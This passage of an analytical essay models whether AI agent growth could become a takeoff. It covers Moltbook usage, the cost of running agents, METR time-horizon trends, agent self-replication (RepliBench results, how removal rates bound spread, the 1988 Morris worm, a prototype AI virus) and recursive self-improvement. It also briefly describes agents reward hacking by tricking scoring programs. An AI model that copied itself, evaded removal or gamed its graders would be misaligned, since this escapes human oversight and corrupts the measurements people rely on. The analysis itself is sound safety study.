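None of this shows that the people who left Moltbook switched their agents off. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* points out that these agents also work as personal assistants and coding tools, with the forum as a sideline. An owner could remove the Moltbook add-on and keep the agent. The decline is therefore only in the use of one site. Someone who holds the current-slope reading can fairly say that agents may have multiplied elsewhere, but can no longer cite Moltbook as evidence.

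### Why early growth doesn't show where it will end

Holtz counted one post on 27 January, 44 on the 28th, about 400 on the 29th and about 7,400 on the 30th, 18.5 times the previous day's count. Two more days of growth at that rate would have produced 2.5 million posts on 1 February alone, more than the site reported for its first two months. Such growth couldn't last, but the early counts contained very little information about when it would stop.

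In exponential growth, every member of a population adds new members at the same rate, however large the population gets. With $N$ for the number of agents and $r$ for the growth rate,

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN$$

Logistic growth starts in the same way but has a ceiling, $K$. The ceiling could be the number of people who are willing to run an agent, or the computing available to run them. Growth slows as the population fills the available room:

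$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

The growth rate per member is now $r(1 - N/K)$. When the population is at a tenth of its ceiling, that rate is still 90% of what it would be with no ceiling. Suppose there are 100,000 agents, and one analyst thinks the ceiling is 1 million while another thinks it is 100 million. The first expects growth per member of $0.9r$ and the second expects $0.999r$. To tell from the growth rate which of them is right, they would have to measure it to within about 10%, on a site where the number of posts had been multiplying by between 9 and 44 each day. They would also need to know $r$, which they can only estimate from the same few days.

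By the time the slowdown is obvious, there isn't much growth left. A logistic population with early growth rate $r$ takes $\ln 9/r$, or about $2.2/r$, to go from a tenth of its ceiling to half of it. Without a ceiling, it would double every $\ln 2/r$, or about $0.69/r$. So a population that appears to be doubling every day can be about three days away from half its final size.

A launch transient needs a different equation, because members leave. With $a(t)$ for the number of arrivals per day and $\delta$ for the share of members who drop out each day,

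$$\frac{dN}{dt} = a(t) - \delta N$$

News coverage increases arrivals, which fall again once most curious people have visited. The population then shrinks. In the first few days, the curve resembles the other two because hardly anyone has been a member long enough to get bored and leave.

The registered total counts every agent that has ever joined, including those that have since become inactive. During a temporary surge at launch, it therefore climbs and levels off, as a logistic population does at its ceiling, while the number of active agents spikes and collapses. Both happened on Moltbook, where someone who watched only the homepage counter would have concluded that nearly 3 million agents had arrived and stayed.

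A better early test is whether the first agents to join keep posting. If most of those that joined on 30 January had still been posting two weeks later, the growth would have been less likely to be a temporary launch surge, whatever happened to the total. This test gives a result sooner than waiting for the total to fall, and it doesn't require guessing the total's upper limit.

The same arithmetic weakens an argument about AI progress in general. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considers it unlikely that the current trends will turn out to be S-curves, the shape of logistic growth, because no flattening is visible so far. But an S-curve at a tenth of its final height hasn't visibly flattened either. The lack of flattening is good evidence that no ceiling is close, but almost no evidence for or against a more distant one, so it doesn't support the sceptics either.

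### Agents in laboratories and companies

Moltbook grew because people were curious about it, and that curiosity faded. Agents that do paid work are a better test of whether growth will last. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, citing figures the company published in September.

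This is a count of running agents, so it isn't directly comparable with any of the Moltbook figures. Little's law, a result from the study of queues, connects them. It states that the average number of jobs in progress equals the rate at which jobs start multiplied by the average time each takes:

$$L = \lambda W$$

A Moltbook agent on the default schedule starts a job every 30 minutes. If we assume that reading the feed and writing a comment takes one minute, which is probably about right, then a thirtieth of the agents are running at any moment. For the 124,000 agents of the busiest week, that gives about 4,100. To reach 30,000, each agent would have had to work for more than seven minutes out of every thirty. So a single company's internal platform in August was probably running several times as many agents as were ever running on Moltbook at one moment. The estimate leaves out agents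 that read the forum without posting, and work the agents did for their owners elsewhere.

Anthropic's agents also seem to have been busy. The company's monitoring covered more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If 30,000 agents ran all month, each made a decision about every 80 seconds on average.

One month's figure can't show whether the number of agents is growing. Anthropic says it will publish such measures regularly, so later releases may show a trend. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task while a human supervises, rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. It would be surprising if the number of agents hadn't risen too, but this evidence is indirect, because the share could also rise if each agent did more.

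By Little's law, the average number of agents running at once equals the rate at which they start multiplied by their average running time, so longer turns mean more running agents even if people start no more of them. The median turn in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lasts around 45 seconds, and The Decoder reports that this has stayed fairly stable. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. This rise probably has little effect on the number of running agents, because turns that rare can add only a few seconds to the average unless some of them are extremely long. If ordinary turns lengthened in the same proportion, the number of running agents would nearly double with no new users.

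Outside the laboratories, the growth is mostly in software development. According to The Decoder, Anthropic studied how people use its agents and found that they are widely used in that field and barely used anywhere else. The company calls this the "early days of agent adoption". That leaves plenty of room for growth, but it doesn't show that growth is happening. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has an interest in investors and customers believing that adoption is at an early stage.

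Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* suggests wider adoption. In its survey, 57% of organisations deploy agents for work with several stages, 86% deploy them for production code, and 81% plan more complex uses in 2026. Anthropic sells to this market, so its figures may overstate adoption. Even if every answer is honest, the survey counts organisations rather than agents, so a firm with one agent counts the same as a firm with ten thousand, and the 81% figure covers uses that are only planned. The survey can therefore agree with the study of usage, since nearly every company might be trying agents while programmers account for most of the actual work.

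The number of agents also depends on how developers divide the work. Splitting a job among ten agents instead of giving it to one raises the count tenfold, even though no more work gets done. A census of people is useful because people can't be divided this way. For agents, the amount of computing they use is a more reliable measure than their number.

### What limits the number running

Accounts cost nothing to create, but every running agent needs computing and somebody to pay for it. If $C$ is the computing available for agents, $c$ is what one agent uses while it runs, $B$ is what operators are willing to spend per hour, and $p$ is the price of running one agent for an hour, then

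$$N_{\text{running}} \le \min\left(\frac{C}{c}, \frac{B}{p}\right)$$

In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, nine agents worked in parallel on an open-ended problem in AI safety research. They worked for 800 hours in total and used roughly $18,000 of computing, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That comes to about $22.50 per agent-hour. At this price, running one agent day and night would cost about $197,000 a year.

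At the same price, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would cost $675,000 an hour, or about $5.9 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because a research agent runs experiments, which may take more computing than the agent itself, and much of the work on the internal platform is presumably lighter. But even at a tenth of the price, the bill would be about $590 million a year, so a company would keep that many agents running only if it thought their work was worth the money.

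At the same price, running all 1.5 million accounts registered on Moltbook as round-the-clock research agents would have cost about $296 billion a year, or $17 million for each of the 17,000 owners. The registered count is therefore a poor guide to how much the agents were doing. Hobbyists could afford their agents because a Moltbook agent works for perhaps a minute in every thirty and needs far less computing than a research project. Owners still pay a little each time an agent runs, which gives them a reason to remove the forum from its checklist once the novelty has gone.

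The ceiling moves, although the logistic equation treats it as a constant, $K$. More data centres raise the available computing, $C$, and more efficient models lower the computing per agent, $c$. If $C$ doubles and $c$ halves, four times as many agents can run. But developers often use the extra computing to run larger models or to let them work on a problem for longer. That raises $c$ again, so a laboratory that wants more capable agents may end up with fewer of them. When computing limits the number of running agents, that number grows at the growth rate of $C$ minus the growth rate of $c$.

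The number of running agents can keep rising for years, but it can't keep multiplying eighteenfold overnight, as the number of posts on Moltbook once did. It can jump suddenly when a company moves existing machines from other work to agents, but each jump uses up spare capacity, and further growth then requires new chips, cheaper models or larger budgets. People currently supply those budgets. Whether agents could earn enough to support themselves and multiply without human help is a separate question from how many there are.

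It is also unclear how much each additional agent adds to a network's capability. The essay *Controversy surrounding Moltbook obscures its very real, novel, unexpressed and rapidly emerging safety risks* discusses whether a large enough network could solve problems that its members couldn't solve alone, so that adding agents would substitute for better models or more computing power. It cites research that found diminishing returns from combining AI models, but argues that this limit applies to passively pooling the answers of fixed models, whereas agents in a network can modify themselves to some degree and may develop new behaviour over time. That is possible in principle, but on Moltbook the underlying models were fixed and the agents seldom answered one another, so there is little reason to think that the network was more capable with a hundred thousand agents than with ten thousand.

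## How fast each agent is improving, and how far the trend can be extended

A network of agents can become more capable without gaining members. An agent's operator can switch it to a newer model in the settings. The agent keeps its files and accounts, and has the new model's ability from its next heartbeat. Agents therefore improve as companies release better models. The best-known measure of a model's ability is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do on their own, devised the measure and keeps the main record of it.

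### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR explains that it times skilled professionals, whom it pays to do most of the tasks, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. Each model then attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt pass or fail.

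Models fail more often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to that decline. With $t$ for the length of a task, the chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

METR fits $h$ and $\beta$ to each model's results. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, so $\beta$ is about 0.6.

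A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 12 hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person does. The human times come from people new to the problem, so METR compares a two-hour task with two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker.

### The measurements so far

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) released *Time Horizon 1.1*, which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger suite of tasks. The first five rows below come from that release.

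| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
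| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | too long for the suite to measure |

The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which also quotes METR's David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." When METR added Mythos Preview in May, it noted on the chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite.

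On 3 March METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, which had penalised large values of $\beta$ and so made every curve a little too flat (METR, 2026). For a strong model, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the mistake inflated the horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% drop is only a third of a doubling, or about six weeks of progress if horizons double every four months.

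The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continues on tasks that a program can check, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

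### One dataset, three doubling times

*Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days if the fit starts in 2019, 131 days if it starts in 2023 and 89 days if it starts in 2024. With the previous task suite, the fit starting in 2023 had given 165 days. The new tasks made the trend steeper because they lowered the two GPT-4 estimates by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimates for the more recent GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%.

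Opus 4.6 came out a week after that table, so its result can be used to test the two trends. Starting from Opus 4.5, the 196-day trend predicted a horizon of about 7 hours for February 2026, and the 89-day trend predicted about 9.4 hours. METR measured 12 hours, which is closer to the faster trend's prediction, but the interval of 5 to 66 hours contains both predictions, so the result hardly distinguishes them.

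Other estimates of the doubling time are around four months. Newsroom America gives that figure but attributes it to METR's original chart, which showed seven. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, implies a similar doubling time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. In September 2026, Epoch AI, which produces the index, put the rise of the best score at about 14 points a year, which works out to 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 4.3 months. This estimate is not fully independent evidence, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's own horizons.

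Suppose we want to know when a model could do a month of human work, which is 167 working hours. From 16 hours that takes

$$\log_2\left(\frac{167}{16}\right) \approx 3.4 \text{ doublings}$$

Naam gives Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of 4 hours, two doublings shorter than its 50% horizon. METR finds that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so the same doubling times can be used for both.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | To 167 hours at 50% success | To 167 hours at 80% success |
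|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 10 months | 16 months |
| 4 months | later estimates | 14 months | 22 months |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 15 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 22 months | 35 months |

Counting from May 2026, the dates run from March 2027 to spring 2029, and the choice of when to start the fit accounts for a year or more of the difference. Uncertainty about the current level matters just as much, since the two ends of the interval for Opus 4.6 are 3.7 doublings apart, or 15 months at a doubling every four months. Still, all these dates are earlier than 2030, the date METR's researchers first extrapolated.

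Takeoff also requires the rate of improvement to rise. In November, METR reported on 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looks only at public models can argue for a single jump at Mythos and an unchanged rate otherwise. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Naam adds that some of it came from Anthropic catching up with its competitors. A steeper trend alone can't show how much of the acceleration AI itself caused through research feedback.

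### Success half the time

A worker who failed half of all assignments would soon be fired. At higher success rates, the horizons are far shorter, and they don't always change with the 50% horizon. When METR first measured Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was the longest on record, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

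METR (2026) makes a similar point in a note on the measure's limits, written by one of the method's main authors. Some tasks are worth automating only if the success rate is at least 98%. At that rate, the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a task length of about one minute. This figure shouldn't be taken literally, because METR thinks its curves are too flat at the short end. METR also says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks at every length. But the figure does show that a 12-hour horizon reveals little about dependable work.

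A model with a 50% success rate at a given task length may reliably complete some tasks of that length and reliably fail others. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If failures were random, with the same risk in every hour of work, the 50% horizon would be about three times the 80% horizon ($\ln 2/\ln 1.25 \approx 3.1$). For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about ten, or between four and six under METR's alternative fits. So failure depends partly on the kind of task, and a user who learns which kinds the model handles well can get a success rate far above 50% by assigning only those.

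How much reliability matters also depends on the use. A company that lets an agent handle its payroll needs it to be right nearly every time, while an attacker who can try a thousand computers needs to succeed only once. Much of Karpathy's list consists of risks like the attacker's, and for those the 50% horizon may even be too strict a measure. Research falls in between, because a failed experiment does little harm if someone notices that it failed.

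### When the tasks run out

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By February 2026, the enlarged suite was "nearly saturated", according to METR's progress report (2026). It contained no task longer than 30 hours, so a 167-hour horizon is more than five times as long as any of its tasks.

METR also knows least about the long tasks. It had human completion times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it estimated the rest. When it compared estimated lengths with real ones on other tasks, 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four. The highest values in a set of noisy estimates are usually too high. When METR tried to adjust for this, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by about a third, but the size of that reduction is very uncertain.

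With so few hard tasks, the curve can give odd results. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were better than its real performance. The occasional failures on easy tasks had been flattening the curve, and without them it drops more steeply and reaches 50% at a shorter task length. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because Opus 4.6 had done very well on a handful of optimisation problems among them.

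These problems affect the long trend less than the recent one. The difference between 12 hours and 7 is a large error for anyone choosing a model, but it is only about three quarters of a doubling, and the series since GPT-4 covers about eight doublings. Over one year, an error of that size can make a steady trend look like an accelerating one, or the reverse. The suite is least reliable for measuring whether growth has recently sped up, which is the question that matters most in a dispute about takeoff.

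Equal multiples of the time horizon may not mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes and then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

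If Fithian is right that part of the early growth was easy, the case that progress sped up after 2024 is stronger. It took 21 months to get from GPT-4's 4 minutes to the 40 minutes of OpenAI's o1, and only 11 more to reach the 5 hours of Opus 4.5, so models covered the harder stretch in about half the time.

### Whether the curve could level off

METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to the time horizons because it has seen no slowdown and because small changes in the early data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. As with the early counts on Moltbook, the lack of a slowdown so far doesn't rule out a distant ceiling.

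If task length had a ceiling of 160 hours, just short of a working month, growth at 16 hours would be only a tenth slower than with no ceiling. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which is too wide to detect a slowdown of that size. The measurements are therefore compatible with a curve that never reaches a month. But nobody has given a particular reason for a ceiling at that length, and a much higher ceiling wouldn't delay the first month-long task by much.

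The trend could also bend upwards. METR's note mentions the argument that a truly general AI would have an infinite time horizon. A competent person can work on a project for years because they notice and correct their mistakes, and a model that did this well enough would no longer fail more often on longer tasks. In that case, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, but nobody knows when that would start. In the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changing the one parameter that controls this bend can move the predicted date of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

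### Benchmarks and real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or cause a catastrophe. The tasks are artificial, in that a program scores all of them and few penalize mistakes or involve a scarce resource. The human times come from a small, biased sample. METR itself lists most of these differences from real work. It has also found that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, because models interpret images poorly. If horizons double every four months, that is a lag of about two years.

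Naam makes a similar complaint with better evidence, because OpenAI and Google have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their own researchers' tasks. He calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for vague requests and broken tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's horizons and the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the famous charts badly mislead people about how capable AI is and how fast it is improving.

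He is right about the level. His conclusion about growth depends on the success rate he chose. In its November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two ranges of task length, measured in estimated human working time. Putting the middle of each range into METR's curve gives a rough horizon for each month:

| OpenAI's own research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
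| Success on 2 to 4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4 to 8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which isn't much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon hardly moved, and at that rate it would double about every 19 months. Agents got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but they didn't become dependable on short ones. A curve through two points is crude. The 80% values also lie well outside the range of the data, though the October value happens to match Naam's. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved, which would hide some of the progress.

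If the five-month doubling continues from October 2026, agents would complete half of OpenAI's month-long tasks in about mid-2029, roughly two years later than a similar pace on METR's tasks would imply. The trend therefore still appears on real work, but considerably later, so Witkin's "almost nothing" is an overstatement.

Success also varies with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% that involved launching one, and 25% that involved writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

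Judgement is harder for agents than coding. In METR's November tests, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning depends on rewards, and a program can check whether code runs but not whether a research idea was worth pursuing. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, a regular critic of AI hype, welcomed the new tests and said the result didn't surprise him.

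An earlier METR test measured the cost of progress in open-ended research, using a contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement costs about $2,500 of human work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Those gains are poor value for money, but the best models of a year earlier would have made no progress.

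### The forecasting record

People who predict AI progress have often predicted too little of it. *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* (Karnofsky, 2025) describes how models caught up with people on one new benchmark after another, much faster than expected, and how many prominent claims about what AI couldn't do soon proved false. Progress exceeded predictions again in November 2026. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year, while METR estimated about 2.

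Two things weaken this record as an argument for trusting the slope. Developers mostly build benchmarks from tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, and METR admits in its note that this is true of its own. Fast progress on a new benchmark therefore partly results from the choice of tasks. Karnofsky answers that practical uses of AI have grown quickly too, which benchmark design can't explain. The November surprise is also less clear than it looks, because METR's interval begins at 1.3, the top of Greenblatt's range, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most convincing.

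Some forecasts have also been too high. *AI 2027* predicted that by late 2026 models would complete software tasks that take people months, on a scale like METR's. The highest estimate Naam cites is 30 to 40 hours. It comes from Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and was extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index rather than tested directly. Mowshowitz considers progress to be several months ahead of the same scenario, but he is referring to the speed of AI research, while Naam is referring to the length of tasks.

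Forecasters have tended to expect models to pass a given test later than they did, and to expect more useful work to follow than actually did. People who hold the current-slope reading can fairly cite the first forecasting error against anyone who dismisses agents for what they can't do today. The second error is a reason to doubt any takeoff date that comes from extending a benchmark trend.

### What a more able agent would do

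None of these measurements covers which goals an agent will pursue. In METR's tests, a person sets the goal and a program checks the result. The agents on Moltbook had hardly any goal, and a model with a 16-hour horizon that follows the same checklist might only write better comments.

Agents sometimes pass by tricking the scoring program instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR's reviewers look for such runs and correct the scores, because otherwise the horizon would measure cheating as well as skill. As a result, a model that cheats often can have the same horizon as one that never does, although an operator would have good reason to trust the cheating model less.

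The horizon also doesn't show whether agents will act together. Witkin quotes METR as saying that none of its original tasks involved interacting with other autonomous agents. A longer horizon might make an agent a better partner, since a shared plan takes longer to carry out than a single comment, but it might equally let one agent do the whole job alone.

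## Whether growth in agents feeds itself

People caused almost all the growth described so far. They put agents on Moltbook, gave them work at companies, and trained the models that made each agent more capable. This is adoption, the same process by which telephones spread. In a takeoff, growth in agents would have to cause further growth.

Adoption can feed itself, as when reports of Moltbook's growth drew more visitors to the site, but that loop depended on human curiosity. Two other loops could in principle run without people. Agents could make working copies of themselves, or AI could do the research that produces better AI. Copying would increase the number of agents and research would increase their ability, so evidence for one loop is little evidence for the other.

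### Copies that make copies

In epidemiology, the reproduction number, $R$, is the average number of people that one patient infects. For agents, it is the average number of new self-sustaining copies that one agent produces over its lifetime without human help. A copy that stops running when its owner stops paying isn't self-sustaining. Moltbook provides no evidence of an $R$ above zero, because people installed the agents and paid for them. A post that gets its readers to repost it could have a reproduction number well above one, but the reposts wouldn't increase the number of agents.

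If $N_0$ agents start copying themselves, generation $n$ has

$$N_n = N_0 R^n$$

members. Take 1,000 agents with $R = 0.8$. They make 800 copies, which make 640, and so on until the line dies out. The total is $1{,}000/(1 - 0.8) = 5{,}000$, including the originals. With $R = 1.2$, the tenth generation alone has about 6,200 members and the next is larger still. Just below one, the outbreak ends but can still be big, since $R = 0.99$ gives a total of 100,000.

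How fast this happens depends on the length of a generation. A population with $R = 1.2$ doubles every 3.8 generations, or about four days if an agent takes a day to copy itself and almost a year if it takes three months.

An $R$ above one doesn't guarantee growth either. Suppose the number of copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.2. A line that starts with a single agent then dies out about 69% of the time, because the first few members may happen to leave no copies. A line that starts with 20 agents dies out less than 0.1% of the time. So a few failed escapes wouldn't prove that agents can't spread.

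The average $R$ can also be low when a few agents could keep multiplying. If one agent in a thousand tries to copy itself, $R$ for the whole population is close to zero. But its copies would have the same model and instructions, so they would probably try too, and further growth would depend on $R$ for that agent and its descendants.

### What one copy needs

A copy of an agent needs a model, a computer to run on, and money to pay for the computer. Only an agent built on an open-weight model can copy the model along with itself. The new copy also has to keep running after errors and restarts, and avoid removal long enough to copy itself.

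If an agent makes $b$ copies a day and lasts $L$ days on average, then

$$R = bL$$

If a cloud provider removes such agents after ten days on average, each one must copy itself at least once in that time, on average, to keep the population from shrinking. Removing them twice as fast would halve $R$, for example from 1.8 to 0.9, so defenders could end the outbreak without catching every copy. Each copy would also have to earn enough to keep running. That would be $540 a day at the $22.50 an hour that research agents cost in Anthropic's April experiment, though a simpler agent would need far less.

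The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models have the abilities on this list. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 tests in RepliBench, AISI's collection of self-replication tasks. The tests cover obtaining a model's weights, getting access to computers, copying the model onto them and keeping it there. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

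The tasks are simplified and run in a sealed environment, with simulated payment companies and cloud providers where possible. They test each ability separately. According to AISI, a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, but one that can do them all may still be unable to do the whole job.

That gap could be large. If copying took four steps, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole sequence would work 13% of the time. The figure would be lower if the chances were unequal but had the same average, and AISI found that success did vary by step. Models were best at obtaining money and compute, but struggled to copy themselves onto that compute and keep access to it. If the chances were 90%, 90%, 30% and 30%, the average would still be 60%, but the sequence would work only 7% of the time. An agent that could retry after a failure would do better, provided that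 nobody noticed the first attempt.

In December 2025, AISI judged that the models it had tested were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and wrote that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both statements cover models released up to October of that year, before Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Given the pace of improvement described in the last section, the 60% figure is probably too low for current models, and the judgement about real conditions needs to be reassessed.

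AISI also found that open models trailed the best closed ones by four to eight months. If that gap holds, open models, which no company can switch off, will be able to do whatever a closed model can do towards copying itself within a year. The payment problem may not last either. In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus, built by university and industry researchers, that runs its AI model on the computers it infects. A program like that needs no income, so its $R$ would depend mostly on how fast people cleaned up the infected machines.

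### Where copying stopped in 1988

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself across the early internet. A rough but commonly cited estimate is that it reached 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those connected. It often copied itself onto the same machine repeatedly, until the machine could do nothing else. Administrators disconnected their computers, exchanged fixes and removed most copies within days.

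The worm had a high reproduction number at first, but no such number stays constant. If $R_0$ is the value when every suitable computer is still open to infection, and $s$ is the share that remains open, then

$$R = R_0 s$$

With $R_0 = 5$, growth stops once 80% of the suitable machines have been infected or fixed. The worm couldn't adapt, because its last copy had the same abilities as its first. A population that copies itself quickly without gaining new abilities fills the available space, then shrinks as people remove the copies.

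Unlike the 1988 worm, an AI agent might find new ways to spread as people closed the old ones, which would push $s$ back up. But it also needs much more computing power than the worm did, so fewer machines can run it, and their owners are more likely to notice the bill. Whichever effect is stronger, copies of a model are no more capable than the original, so even a population with $R$ above one wouldn't be a takeoff unless something also made the agents better.

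### When AI does the research

Economists describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses the same law. In the notation used here,

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = c\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

$A$ is the quality of AI software, measured by how little computing it takes to train a model to a given ability. It doubles when the same result needs half the computing. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years, so $A$ rose 700-fold on that measure. $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which $A$ rises, so the left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$. $S$ is research effort, and $c$ is a constant that sets the units.

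$\lambda$ describes how much extra effort speeds up research at a given moment. With $\lambda = 0.6$, doubling the effort raises the pace by only about 52%, because some of the added researchers repeat one another's work. $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in METR's curves) describes how much harder research gets as the software improves and the easy ideas run out.

If $S$ stays the same, growth slows because $A^{-\beta}$ falls as $A$ rises. AI companies have avoided this by adding inputs. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, these companies' staff has doubled or tripled each year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year.

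Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of machines. When $A$ doubles, the same machines can do the work of twice as many researchers, so $S$ doubles too. Putting $S$ in proportion to $A$ gives

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

The growth rate rises with $A$ only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. In this model, the explosion depends on whether improvements arrive faster than the research gets harder.

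The table shows what happens if $\lambda$ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes a year.

| $\lambda/\beta$ | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31 months | 17 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make $A$ about a thousand times as large. This happens even in the slowest row, so a ratio below one does not prove that little will happen. In the last row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* notes that the paper it draws on treats this infinity as the point where the model breaks down, rather than as a forecast.

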